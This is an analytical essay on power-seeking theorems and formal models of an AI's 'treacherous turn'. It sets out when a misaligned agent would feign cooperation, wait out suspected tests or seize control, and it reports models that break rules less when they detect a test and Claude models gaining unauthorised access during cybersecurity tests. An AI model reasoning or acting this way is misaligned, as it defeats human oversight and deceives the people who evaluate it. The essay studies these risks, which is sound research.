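If option a offers every lottery that option b does, no agent has reason to prefer b. The extra lotteries in a are strictly better for some utility functions and for all those close enough to them, so a is the more likely choice overall. If b's lotteries lie strictly inside a's set, a is better for every agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally, because the agent can start from the best lottery in b and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

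Relabelling weakens the result. Suppose position b gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Position a offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and mixtures of the two. If outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped in a's lotteries, a offers b's only lottery and others. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses b, and every agent with the opposite preference chooses a. The two choices are therefore equally likely, because a's extra lotteries help only agents that would have chosen a without them.

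The last relation avoids this problem. Suppose b gives outcome 1 with probability 0.6 and outcomes 2 and 3 with probability 0.2 each, while a gives outcome 2 with probability 0.6 and lets the agent adjust all three probabilities slightly. An agent that strongly prefers outcome 1 still chooses b. An agent that is almost indifferent between outcomes 1 and 2 chooses a for the adjustment, and agents like this make a the more common choice.

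Several items on Bostrom's list fit the relations that need no relabelling. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have obtained much the same one by surviving and doing nothing. An agent can ignore free information, so receiving it removes no lotteries and may add some. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power may let an agent do better at any goal, though Tarsney notes this involves more idealisation. All three cases assume the agent gives up nothing in return, but real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

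### Why no ranking covers every case

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, and so no numerical measure of power, can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. Position a lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Position b lets the agent pick any one outcome, which then has probability 1/2, while the other three have probability 1/6 each.

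| Agent | Average utility at a | Average utility at b |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent chooses a to avoid its one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent chooses b because it wants its one good outcome. A distribution can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions and still consist almost entirely of agents close to either type. Whichever way a and b are ranked, the prediction is therefore wrong for one of these distributions. A similar pair of positions exists with three outcomes and with any number larger than in this example.

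Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery over outcomes, so no agent prefers another position, whatever its goal. Average utility changes smoothly with the probabilities an agent can achieve, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world with many rivals, where gaining power is risky and closes off other options.

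An agent's goal determines how likely success must be before it seeks power. Suppose the four outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing, but it can bid for absolute power, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent expects 1/4 from doing nothing and p from the bid, so it bids once p exceeds 1/4. The easy-to-please agent already expects 3/4, so it bids only when p exceeds 3/4. If greater capability raises p and changes nothing else, each agent starts bidding when p passes its threshold and never switches back. When p is between 1/4 and 3/4, an observer who knows the odds but not the goal can't tell whether the agent will bid.

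### Worth having or worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, power may be useful to an AI that has it but not worth pursuing for one that doesn't. Some people answer that a superintelligent agent could acquire power with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's goals.

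Gallow also tests the thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random. The values the agent assigns to different possible worlds are independent of each other, and each is equally likely to be above or below a common average by any given amount. Under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer any plan A to any plan B as the reverse, so there seems to be little reason to expect convergence.

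The best reply is that the thesis is about kinds of plan, not individual plans. In Gallow's own example, an agent can take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and it values them independently, it is as likely to prefer the first prize to any particular later one as the reverse. But the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. Nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and most plans might similarly begin with acquiring resources.

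Gallow accepts this bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but argues that it need not favour survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Another bias in Gallow's model is towards keeping one's desires. For an agent that values the possible worlds independently and in the same way on average, if changing its desires would commit it to outcome a, while keeping them leaves a choice between a and b, it keeps them two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the broader claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

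The other bias is towards leaving less to chance. When desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much the agent might value a plan is proportional to √(Σp²), where p runs over the probabilities of the worlds the plan could lead to. A plan with four equally likely results has half the spread of a plan with one certain result. The more certain plan is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow points out that an agent may find the results of improving its own cognition hard to predict, which would count against doing so. In reply to comments on the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explained that the bias towards later choices and the bias against chance can favour different plans, and left open which would be stronger.

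Gallow also considers the objection that power is valuable by definition if it means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney answers that the results predict more than which of two options an agent prefers when neither requires a sacrifice. If b's lotteries lie strictly inside a's set, any agent that cares about something will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a. The theorems do not determine how large a risk it will accept, which is the relevant question in Gallow's billionaire case.

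Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the same outcome. Gallow lets the agent care about its own choices, so a prize it waited for is a different outcome from the same prize taken at once. Two different actions therefore never lead to the same outcome, and neither can offer all the lotteries that the other does. Tarsney's agent cares only about where it ends up, so the options in one position can include all the options in another. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and that no prediction could then be certain. But if an observer knows nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so Tarsney thinks some bias towards power may remain.

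### What the theorems leave out

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: that power may help agents achieve many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophic risk needs the third claim, but the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of Thorstad's own goals. Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because of concern for other people and the law.

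Thorstad also objects to how the argument counts states. Suppose designers replace the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so most reward functions favour entering it. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, but that gives up the assumption that lets Turner and colleagues count shutdown as only one state among many. If one instead accepts the result, designers could use Dreamland to make most agents harmless.

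Tarsney's inclusion relation partly avoids this problem because it doesn't count states. If the agent can enter Dreamland tomorrow as easily as today, staying out for now keeps every lottery available in Dreamland and adds others, however many states Dreamland contains. This supports delaying an irreversible step but not refusing it forever, and it doesn't apply if the agent can only enter today.

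Another objection is that designers do not choose goals at random. An agent could help an elderly woman across the road, insult her, rob her or kill her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these actions would favour harming her, but this gives no reason to fear a moderately decent agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but suggest that it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking. A related reply, from Arbital, is that convergence describes what most goals would favour by default and does not predict what any laboratory will build. On that reading, the theorems identify a tendency that designers would have to remove, but counting goals provides no evidence about how likely they are to succeed.

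Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments for convergence assume that some actions promote a goal, so they need an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers accounts based on raising the probability of the goal and on how well the world fits it, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous form of convergence.

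The most direct reply is to drop the idea of promotion. An action promotes a goal by making it more likely than some alternative would, and that comparison can mislead. In Arbital's example, buying a plane ticket to San Francisco for 20,000 dollars helps a traveller get there, compared with staying at home, but it's a poor choice if someone else sells tickets for 400 dollars. Turner and colleagues and Tarsney avoid this problem by comparing the best plan that includes power with the best plan that doesn't. The reply covers only agents that choose by comparing plans this way, and a critic may doubt that AI systems do.

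### An agent with a limited appetite

The theorems compare goals, and the objections mostly concern what an agent gives up to gain power and which goals are considered. To predict what happens as capability grows, we also need to know how the gain from power changes for each goal. The example below uses invented numbers and does not model any real system.

Suppose an agent with skill t produces an output of t, and can acquire resources that double its output to 2t but lower its utility by k. If its utility otherwise equals its output, the resources add t, so it acquires them whenever t exceeds k. Now suppose its utility stops rising once output reaches M. As long as 2t is below M, the gain is still t. Once 2t exceeds M, the resources can raise useful output only from t to M, so the gain is M − t, which shrinks as t grows. The agent therefore acquires the resources only when t is between k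 and M − k. If M is 10 and k is 2, it does so between 2 and 8, because a weaker agent gains too little from doubling its output and a stronger one can get almost everything it wants without the resources.

Its behaviour resembles that of the agent with quadratic utility, which took smaller risks as its wealth approached the level beyond which more money was worth nothing to it. An observer who watched only while t grew from 1 to 7 would see the agent begin to seek resources when it became capable enough, and might expect it to continue.

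The same reversal can affect the whole range of goals. Suppose four agents have limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40, a fifth has no limit, and the resources still cost 2.

| Skill t | Agents that acquire the resources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 of 5 |
| 2.5 | All | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | Limits of 10, 20 and 40, and no limit | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | Limits of 20 and 40, and no limit | 3 of 5 |
| 20 | Limit of 40, and no limit | 2 of 5 |
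| 50 | No limit | 1 of 5 |

Acquiring resources is as convergent as it could be at a skill of 2.5, but by 20 most goals no longer favour it. The agent with no limit continues to favour it as skill rises, so the result at high skill depends on how common such agents are.

### When power-seeking rises with capability

For a given goal, let G(t) be the net payoff from the best plan that includes acquiring power, minus the net payoff from the best plan that does not, at capability level t. The agent seeks power when G(t) is positive. It continues to do so as capability grows if G has single crossing, meaning that once G is positive, it stays positive. If every goal in some class meets this condition, the share of agents seeking power never falls as capability grows, whatever the mix of those goals. Ignoring ties, if most agents in the mix seek power at one level of capability, most also seek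 it at every higher level. Instrumental convergence alone does not establish this. If some goal fails the condition, the share falls at some increase in capability in any mix that contains enough agents with that goal.

When the observer doesn't know what power costs each agent, predicting power-seeking requires more than single crossing. As with any unknown cost, the gain before costs must never shrink as capability grows. In the example, this gain rises up to t = M/2 and then falls, so the condition fails for every agent with a limit.

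Whether the condition holds depends on how the agent becomes more capable. If capability only makes an attempt to gain power more likely to succeed, the condition holds for every goal under which the agent prefers success to failure. It also holds if capability only adds outcomes that require power, as in Montezuma's Revenge when a better explorer reaches more rooms. Suppose an agent can bring about two outcomes without power, ranks all the available outcomes at random, and loses nothing by seeking power. If power makes two more outcomes available, the agent seeks it half the time. If power makes 18 more available, the agent seeks it 90% of the time, and no agent that already sought power stops seeking it.

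The condition can fail when capability also improves what the agent can do without power. Suppose one outcome is available without power and four with it, and greater capability increases these numbers to two and eight. Four fifths of random goals favour power both before and after, but individual agents switch in both directions. An agent that sought power stops if its favourite is now the new outcome available without power, and an agent that did not seek power starts if its favourite is now one of the four new outcomes available with it.

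The choice also depends on what the agent gives up to acquire the resources, which does not always shrink with skill. If acquiring them takes 60 per cent of the agent's working time, a more skilled agent gives up more output. Doubling its productivity for the remaining 40 per cent yields 0.8t instead of t, so even an agent with no limit never acquires them. If greater skill instead reduces what the agent gives up, the agent with a limit of 10 acquires the resources over a wider range of t. Once t reaches 10, however, they add nothing, so it has no reason to give up even a little for them.

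A limited appetite resembles one of the remedies Thorstad proposes in response to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In the model, an agent divides its resources between regions of the universe, one of which contains humanity. If changes in a region could lower the agent's utility by at most c, the agent will take resources from that region whenever doing so gains it more than c elsewhere. If its gains elsewhere grow without limit, they will eventually exceed c, however large c is. Thorstad suggests that designers could give the human region a large weight, bound the agent's utility or make the agent risk-averse. A bound limits the gains elsewhere, so a large enough c protects the region at every level of capability. With a smaller c, the agent may still take the resources at middling capability, as the agent with a limit of 10 did between 2 and 8.

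The agent with a limit may also want power as insurance. Suppose its skill is above 10, but its production fails completely one time in ten, and the extra resources would provide a backup that never fails. The resources would raise its average useful output from 9 to 10, so it would give up anything less than 1 to get them, but not 2. If greater skill reduces the failure rate to one in a hundred, the backup adds only 0.1. If the failures come from outside and skill can't prevent them, the gain stays at 1, and an agent that has everything it wants will keep acquiring protection whenever it has to give up less than that.

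## How gradual growth can produce a sudden change of behaviour

The agent that could double its output at a cost of 2 acquired the extra resources when its skill was just above 2, but not when it was just below. Its skill and the payoff it could get grew gradually, but its behaviour changed suddenly. In 1959, the mathematician Claude Berge proved a theorem that explains how this can happen.

### Berge's maximum theorem

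The theorem concerns the best attainable payoff, V(t), and the set of best choices, M(t), at capability level t. It assumes that the payoff f(x, t) changes continuously with both the option x and t, that the option set is compact (for lists of numbers, this means bounded and including its own edges), and that no option appears or disappears abruptly as t changes. V(t) is then continuous. M(t) may not be, but it has the weaker property that if a sequence of options are best at capability levels that approach t, and the options approach x, then x is best at t.

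The proof of this property is short when the option set stays fixed. Let xₙ be the best option at level tₙ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then f(xₙ, tₙ) ≥ f(y, tₙ) for every option y. Since f is continuous, taking the limit gives f(x, t) ≥ f(y, t).

An agent's choice can therefore jump only at a capability level where the old and new options are equally good. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of entry, this happens at t = 2, where staying out and running the activity at scale 2 are both worth 0. As t passes 2, the scale of the activity jumps from 0 to 2, but the agent's payoff rises gradually from 0. At t = 2.1, the agent runs the activity at scale 2.1 and gains only about 0.2.

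The theorem also gives a condition that rules out jumps. If the options form a convex set, so that any mixture of two options is also an option, and every mixture is strictly better than the worse of the two, then there is only one best option at each capability level, and it changes continuously with t. A jump requires a gap between the options, or a payoff with more than one peak or a flat top. The fixed-cost example has a gap, because staying out costs nothing while even the smallest scale of activity costs 2.

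A jump can also happen when the agent can choose any level in a range. Suppose an agent devotes a share x of its effort to a task. If the benefit is tx and the cost is x², the best share is t/2, which rises smoothly with t until it reaches 1. If the benefit is tx² and the cost is x, a small share achieves little, and any intermediate share is worse than one of the extremes. The agent then devotes none of its effort to the task while t is below 1 and all of it once t is above 1.

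Both payoffs have increasing differences, so in both cases effort never falls as t grows. Monotonicity therefore doesn't rule out jumps, but it does limit them. If effort never falls and stays between 0 and 1, its jumps add up to at most 1, so at most one can be larger than a half.

Letting the agent choose at random between two options gives it intermediate choices but doesn't remove the sudden switch from one to the other. The average payoff is linear in the probability of picking the second option, so the best probability is 0 or 1 unless the options tie.

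### A model of the treacherous turn

Bostrom described the treacherous turn in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the scenario into three stages. At low intelligence, an AI's values differ from people's, but this hardly matters because it can do only simple tasks. At intermediate intelligence, it realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its values, so it pretends to share their values. At high intelligence, it takes control and pursues its own values.

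A simple model gives the agent two options. It can cooperate, which is worth C to it, or attempt a takeover, which succeeds with probability p. Success is worth W and failure is worth −L. The attempt is the better choice when pW − (1 − p)L exceeds C, so the agent switches at

p* = (C + L)/(W + L).

If W is 100, L is 50 and C is 10, the threshold is 60/150 = 0.4. The table adds the assumption that the agent's work is worth 100p to people while it cooperates and nothing once it stops.

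| Chance of success p | Value of an attempt | Value of cooperating | Agent's usefulness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −35 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −20 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | −5 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.39 | 8.5 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.41 | 11.5 | 10 | 0 |

As p rises, the agent's choice changes only once, at p = 0.4, where the advantage of an attempt, 150p − 60, becomes positive. The agent's usefulness to people rises up to that threshold and then collapses. Extending the trend from the first four rows would give a usefulness of 41 in the last row. The agent's own payoff does not reflect the size of the change, since it rises only from 10 to 11.5.

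How much we can learn from a record of cooperation depends on where dangerous agents' thresholds might be. Suppose half of all agents would never attempt a takeover, and the thresholds of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has cooperated up to p = 0.39 is then harmless with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61), or about 62 per cent. If it has cooperated up to 0.9, the probability is about 91 per cent. But if every dangerous agent has a threshold of 0.4 or more, cooperation up to 0.39 leaves the probability at 50 per cent, because both kinds of agent would have cooperated up to that point.

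### What moves the threshold

The condition for an attempt is easier to read in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) > (C + L)/(W − C).

Compared with cooperating, the agent gains W − C if the attempt succeeds and loses C + L if it fails. The threshold is lower when success (W) is worth more, and higher when failure (L) is worse or cooperation (C) is more rewarding.

| Change from W = 100, L = 50, C = 10 | Threshold |
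|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Success is worth 200 | 0.24 |
| Failure costs 100 | 0.55 |
| Failure costs nothing | 0.10 |
| Cooperation is worth 40 | 0.60 |
| Cooperation is worth nothing | 0.33 |

Raising the penalty L has a diminishing effect on the threshold. An increase from 50 to 100 adds 0.15, but L would have to reach 800 to bring the threshold to 0.9, and no penalty brings it to 1. Making cooperation worth more than success removes the threshold.

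*Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives two reasons an agent might cooperate while weak. It may get more from trade than it could take by force, or it may want to appear friendly so its programmers have less reason to shut it down or change its goals. In the model, good terms of trade raise C, and the risk of being shut down or changed raises L.

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for an employee who could try to steal 10 million dollars from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she would value the money while on the run, how badly she wants to avoid failure, and how content she is with her job, which correspond to W, L and C. It also depends on how much she dislikes lying and stealing, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. If inhibition lowers the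 value of an attempt by I, whether or not it succeeds, the threshold becomes (C + L + I)/(W + L). An inhibition of 20 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.53.

Carlsmith argues that much of the classic case for expecting takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it could succeed easily and in many ways. How bad failure would be then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. That leaves only the comparison between W and C. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent AI might plausibly gain this much power, especially if progress is fast, but that people may well be able to prevent it.

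For less powerful systems, the value of cooperating matters more. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that such AIs would value the best peaceful alternative at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with people's. In the example, this would lower the threshold only to 0.33, because the agent would still fear a failed attempt.

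Safety measures can move p and the threshold in the same direction. Suppose p is 0.45, so the agent would attempt a takeover. New restrictions reduce p to 0.3, but they also make cooperating unpleasant for the agent, so C falls from 10 to −10. The threshold drops to 40/150, or about 0.27, and the agent still attempts a takeover. If the restrictions had left C at 10, they would have prevented the attempt.

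### When cooperation also becomes more valuable

A more capable agent may also get more from cooperating, for example because people pay more for better work. Let p = t and C = 10 + ct, where c measures how fast the value of cooperation grows. The agent attempts a takeover when 150t − 50 exceeds 10 + ct, which means

t > 60/(150 − c).

The agent switches at t = 0.4 if c is 0 and at t = 0.6 if c is 50. If c is above 90, it doesn't switch at any t up to 1. At t = 1, success is certain and worth 100, so cooperation has to be worth more than 100 to prevent the switch. Sharing some of the gains from the agent's growing skill delays the switch, but prevents it only if cooperation becomes better than certain victory. This is easier if the agent's wants are limited, because cooperation may already satisfy almost all of them.

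The agent could also switch to an attempt and later back to cooperation. This requires the advantage of an attempt, pW − (1 − p)L − C, to turn positive and later fall below zero. It might fall because C, the rewards of cooperating, grows quickly, because W shrinks, or because people improve their defences faster than the agent improves its skill. Suppose C = 10 + 100t³, which grows slowly at first and quickly later. An attempt is then the better choice only when t is between about 0.47 and 0.92.

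An agent that grew gradually through this range might never switch back to cooperating, because it would already have tried to take over and either won or lost. The return to cooperation matters when developers compare separate systems, or when a new version raises an agent's capability from below 0.47 to above 0.92 in one step.

### Why the switch may not happen at the threshold

The threshold p* is based on comparing an attempt now with never making one, but an agent may do better by waiting. Suppose its chance of success is 0.5 this year and will be 0.7 next year. Cooperation is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total over an unlimited future with a discount factor of 0.9. An attempt now is worth 25. An attempt next year will be worth 55 at that time, so waiting a year and then attempting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 55 = 50.5 now. The agent therefore waits, even though its chance of success is already above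 the threshold of 0.4.

The agent has less reason to wait if it expects to be replaced. If there is a 60 per cent chance that developers will replace it within the year, and being replaced is worth 0 to it, then waiting is worth only 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 55 = 20.8, so it acts now. The incumbent that went to war before its rival could grow stronger had a similar reason.

Suspicion can also delay the switch. Developers might offer the agent a fake opportunity to see what it does. If the agent thinks the opportunity is genuine with probability r, and an attempt in a test counts as a failure, its chance of success falls from p to rp. An opportunity with p = 0.9 then tempts it only if r is above 0.44. The possibility of tests therefore discourages real attempts, but an agent may pass a test only because it suspected one.

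The agent may also fail to notice that a takeover is possible. Carlsmith lists considering such plans as a precondition for carrying them out. If the agent in the example first considers a takeover when p is 0.6, the value of its best plan jumps from 10 to 40. Berge's theorem doesn't rule out this jump because the new option appears abruptly, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

### The shopkeeper game

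*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) studies versions of a game that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016, based on the Legend of Zelda video games. An agent collects crystals for a shopkeeper, who pays it with hearts from a machine. The agent could get unlimited hearts by operating the machine directly, so the shopkeeper surrounds the machine with ice. If the agent has a bow, it can break ice, which it must do to reach some crystals, but it can also kill the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper can shut the agent down, which penalizes the agent and makes it start again.

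These precautions lower p and raise L. They also make misbehaviour more drastic, because the agent can no longer use the machine without first killing the shopkeeper.

Michaël Trazzi's *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (2018) implements the proposal as a working program. Each round lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent's bow kills the shopkeeper with probability 0.5. The agent then receives a bow that never fails. It gains 1 point for a heart, loses 10 for a failed shot at the shopkeeper, and loses 100 for trying to use the machine while the shopkeeper is alive. The agent kept a table of how well each action had worked in each situation. After 2,000 rounds, it delivered crystals while it had the weak bow and killed the shopkeeper once it had the strong one.

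The takeover model predicts this switch. The map resets whenever the agent gets a heart, so the agent has to kill the shopkeeper again before each use of the machine. With the weak bow, it fails once on average before it succeeds, so it loses an average of 10 for each heart, which is worth 1. If W is 1, L is 10 and C is between 0 and 1, the threshold for p is above 0.9, so the agent cooperates when p is 0.5 and attacks when p is 1.

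Trazzi acknowledged that the agent neither modelled the shopkeeper nor concealed anything. It could see which bow it had, and the rewards penalised it for misbehaving while it was weak. One reader objected that the agent had to learn by trial and error that killing the shopkeeper brought more reward, whereas an agent making a real treacherous turn would predict this before acting. Trazzi suggested treating the first 1,999 rounds as planning inside the agent's mind and the last as its real decision. Another reader wanted the agent's capability to grow more naturally. Trazzi replied that there would still be a threshold, because at each level either cooperating or killing the shopkeeper would give the higher expected reward.

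Ashcraft and colleagues found that Trazzi's agent had memorised a fixed sequence of moves. It failed completely when they changed its starting position. They then tried to produce the switch in agents that used neural networks, which can learn more general rules. They varied the positions of objects and adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper always earned a higher reward once the agent had the strong bow. The agents learned to deliver crystals, then stopped exploring and never discovered the higher-reward alternative. They switched only when the researchers directly trained them to. The same was true in a simpler game, where a shortcut brought a penalty only if a supervisor was present.

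These agents kept cooperating even when it was no longer the best choice. This shows that a learner that improves in small steps may not cross the gap between two good strategies, even when the rewards favour crossing it. The result is weaker evidence about agents that can foresee the results of a strategy they have never tried. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US government programme behind the experiments, also records that no treacherous turn arose naturally, but it covers the same line of work and is not an independent test.

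### Whether early attempts would give a warning

Some researchers expect an AI with bad values to reveal them early. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in response to Bostrom's book that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but there is no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying the question in AIs less intelligent than humans. Baum and colleagues called Goertzel's alternative a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with undesirable values behaves badly before it can deceive people about them.

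In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel's main argument is that faking human values is harder than having them, because the values are complex and lies become difficult to keep consistent. If an AI has little spare computing power and people teach it consistently, it is therefore likely to adopt their values sincerely. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* calls this the value learning thesis.

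The argument applies only to AIs with little spare computing power, and an AI may have more to spare as it becomes more capable. Faking may also be easier than Goertzel suggests. In the takeover model, an agent below its threshold cooperates because that is its best choice, so it has little to hide unless someone asks about its goals or inspects its reasoning. Baum and colleagues add that detection depends on how hard people look, so even a clumsy deceiver may succeed if nobody is trying to catch it.

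Even an agent that makes no mistake could give a warning, because an early attempt may fail. An agent that acts as soon as p passes 0.4 fails nearly six times in ten. But heavier penalties make such warnings rarer. If the penalty for failure is 350 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 0.8, so the agent waits longer and its first attempt succeeds four times in five.

Misjudging the odds makes early failures more common. Suppose an agent acts only when it estimates its chance of success at more than 0.4. If the true chance is 0.25 and the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.2 of it, the agent makes an attempt one time in eight, and three quarters of these attempts fail. If its estimates are never wrong by more than 0.1, it makes no attempt until the true chance passes 0.3. Better information therefore removes some of the early failures that would have served as a warning.

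Random errors in choosing can smooth the switch. Under the softmax rule, the agent makes an attempt with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λG)), where λ is its precision and G = 150p − 60 is the advantage of an attempt. With a precision of 0.1, this probability rises from 5 to 95 per cent as p goes from about 0.2 to 0.6. With a precision of 1, the same rise happens between 0.38 and 0.42.

Errors are more likely to give warning when an agent makes many decisions. At p = 0.1, an agent with a precision of 0.1 makes an attempt in about 1 per cent of its decisions, so it has a two in three chance of making at least one attempt in 100 decisions. Even at p = 0.3, an agent with a precision of 1 would make an attempt only about once in three million decisions. If more computing power makes choices more precise, the most capable agents give the least warning. Higher stakes have the same effect in this model,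 because multiplying W, L and C by ten is equivalent to multiplying precision by ten.

The benefit of a warning also depends on how developers respond to it. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents are harmless, 20 would attempt a takeover too early, and 20 would wait until their chances were good. If developers remove only the agents that act too early, the share of dangerous agents falls from 40 to 25 per cent, but none of the remaining dangerous agents will reveal itself by a premature attempt. Developers would gain more by using the early failures to find and correct the cause in all the agents.

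### Many agents at once

A population can change gradually even if each member changes suddenly. Suppose agents differ only in how much they value cooperation, with C spread evenly between 0 and 90, so that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0.33 and 0.93. Then 11 per cent attempt a takeover at p = 0.4, 28 per cent at 0.5 and 61 per cent at 0.7. The first attempts could alert people long before most agents would act.

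This protection weakens if the agents are copies of one system, because copies with the same goals and opportunities have the same threshold. It also weakens if one agent's attempt helps others succeed. Suppose an agent's chance of success rises in proportion to the share of other agents that join in. If full participation raises that chance by 0.3, the share attempting a takeover still grows smoothly, but twice as fast as it would without this help. If full participation raises it by 0.8, each group that joins leads a larger group to join, and the whole population switches as soon as the first agents do. The change is sudden whenever the increase from full participation exceeds the spread of the thresholds, which is 0.6 here. Even a smooth change offers little protection if one successful takeover is enough to end human control.

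A 2026 model by EleutherAI, an AI research group, tracks the share of AI development work that makes future systems harder to oversee. In the model, failures to contain this share are generally smooth, though the fastest take only months. This holds only while the model's parameters stay constant. If cooperative work suddenly starts to produce uncooperative AI by accident more often, the failure becomes abrupt.

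## What AI systems have done as they became more capable

The predictions so far are about how one agent's choices change as it becomes more capable while its goal stays the same. That comparison is rarely possible with real AI systems, because a more capable model has usually also been trained differently, and training affects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

The table uses invented rates of rule-breaking to illustrate the problem.

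| | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 10% | 30% |
| New training | 2% | 6% |

Extra capability triples the rate under either kind of training. But if the developer releases the less capable model with the old training and later the more capable one with the new training, an observer sees the rate fall from 10 to 6 per cent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it breaks a rule in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 2 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If one version recognises one test in ten and the next recognises nine in ten, the measured rate falls from 18.2 to 3.8 per cent, even though behaviour outside tests has not changed.

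Behaviour in tests can also look worse than behaviour elsewhere, because a model that mistakes a real target for a simulated one may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

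A clean test would change capability in only one way and keep the goal, the task, the instructions and the model's beliefs about being tested the same. It would compare at least three levels of capability, because comparing only two can't reveal a jump or a reversal between them. Researchers come closest when they give a single trained model more time to reason or more power over others. Comparing models of different sizes is less reliable, even if they were trained on the same data, because a larger model may learn a different goal from it.

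### Reinforcement learners with a flawed reward

Small reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error to obtain a reward, take so little compute that researchers can train them many times under the same reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments in which the training reward differed from what the designers wanted. They varied capability in four ways: the model's size, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained.

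The more capable agents often earned a higher training reward but a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply at a particular level of capability, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

Berge's theorem allows the true reward to drop suddenly when an agent switches strategies, even though the training reward it maximises changes smoothly. The agent's usefulness to people collapsed in the same way in the takeover model. But a trained agent may not be choosing optimally, so a sudden drop could also mean that it had only just discovered a strategy that already earned more training reward.

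Later experiments didn't always find a sharp drop. When Gao and colleagues used a proxy to select from more and more candidate answers, the true score rose and then fell smoothly. Each extra candidate changes the odds of selecting a bad answer only slightly, so the average score can change gradually even if the answers are very different. In the shopkeeper game, neural-network agents failed to make a profitable switch until researchers trained them to. So whether a change is abrupt depends on how the system searches and learns, as well as on the rewards.

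### Longer reasoning in the same model

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can change how long a model reasons without retraining it, which keeps most other things fixed. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, using tasks they had designed to reveal harm from longer reasoning.

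The experiments varied the length of the model's reasoning in two ways. One set-up used phrases such as "think harder" and a length limit, or a built-in setting, to get more or less reasoning. The other let the model decide how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question by length.

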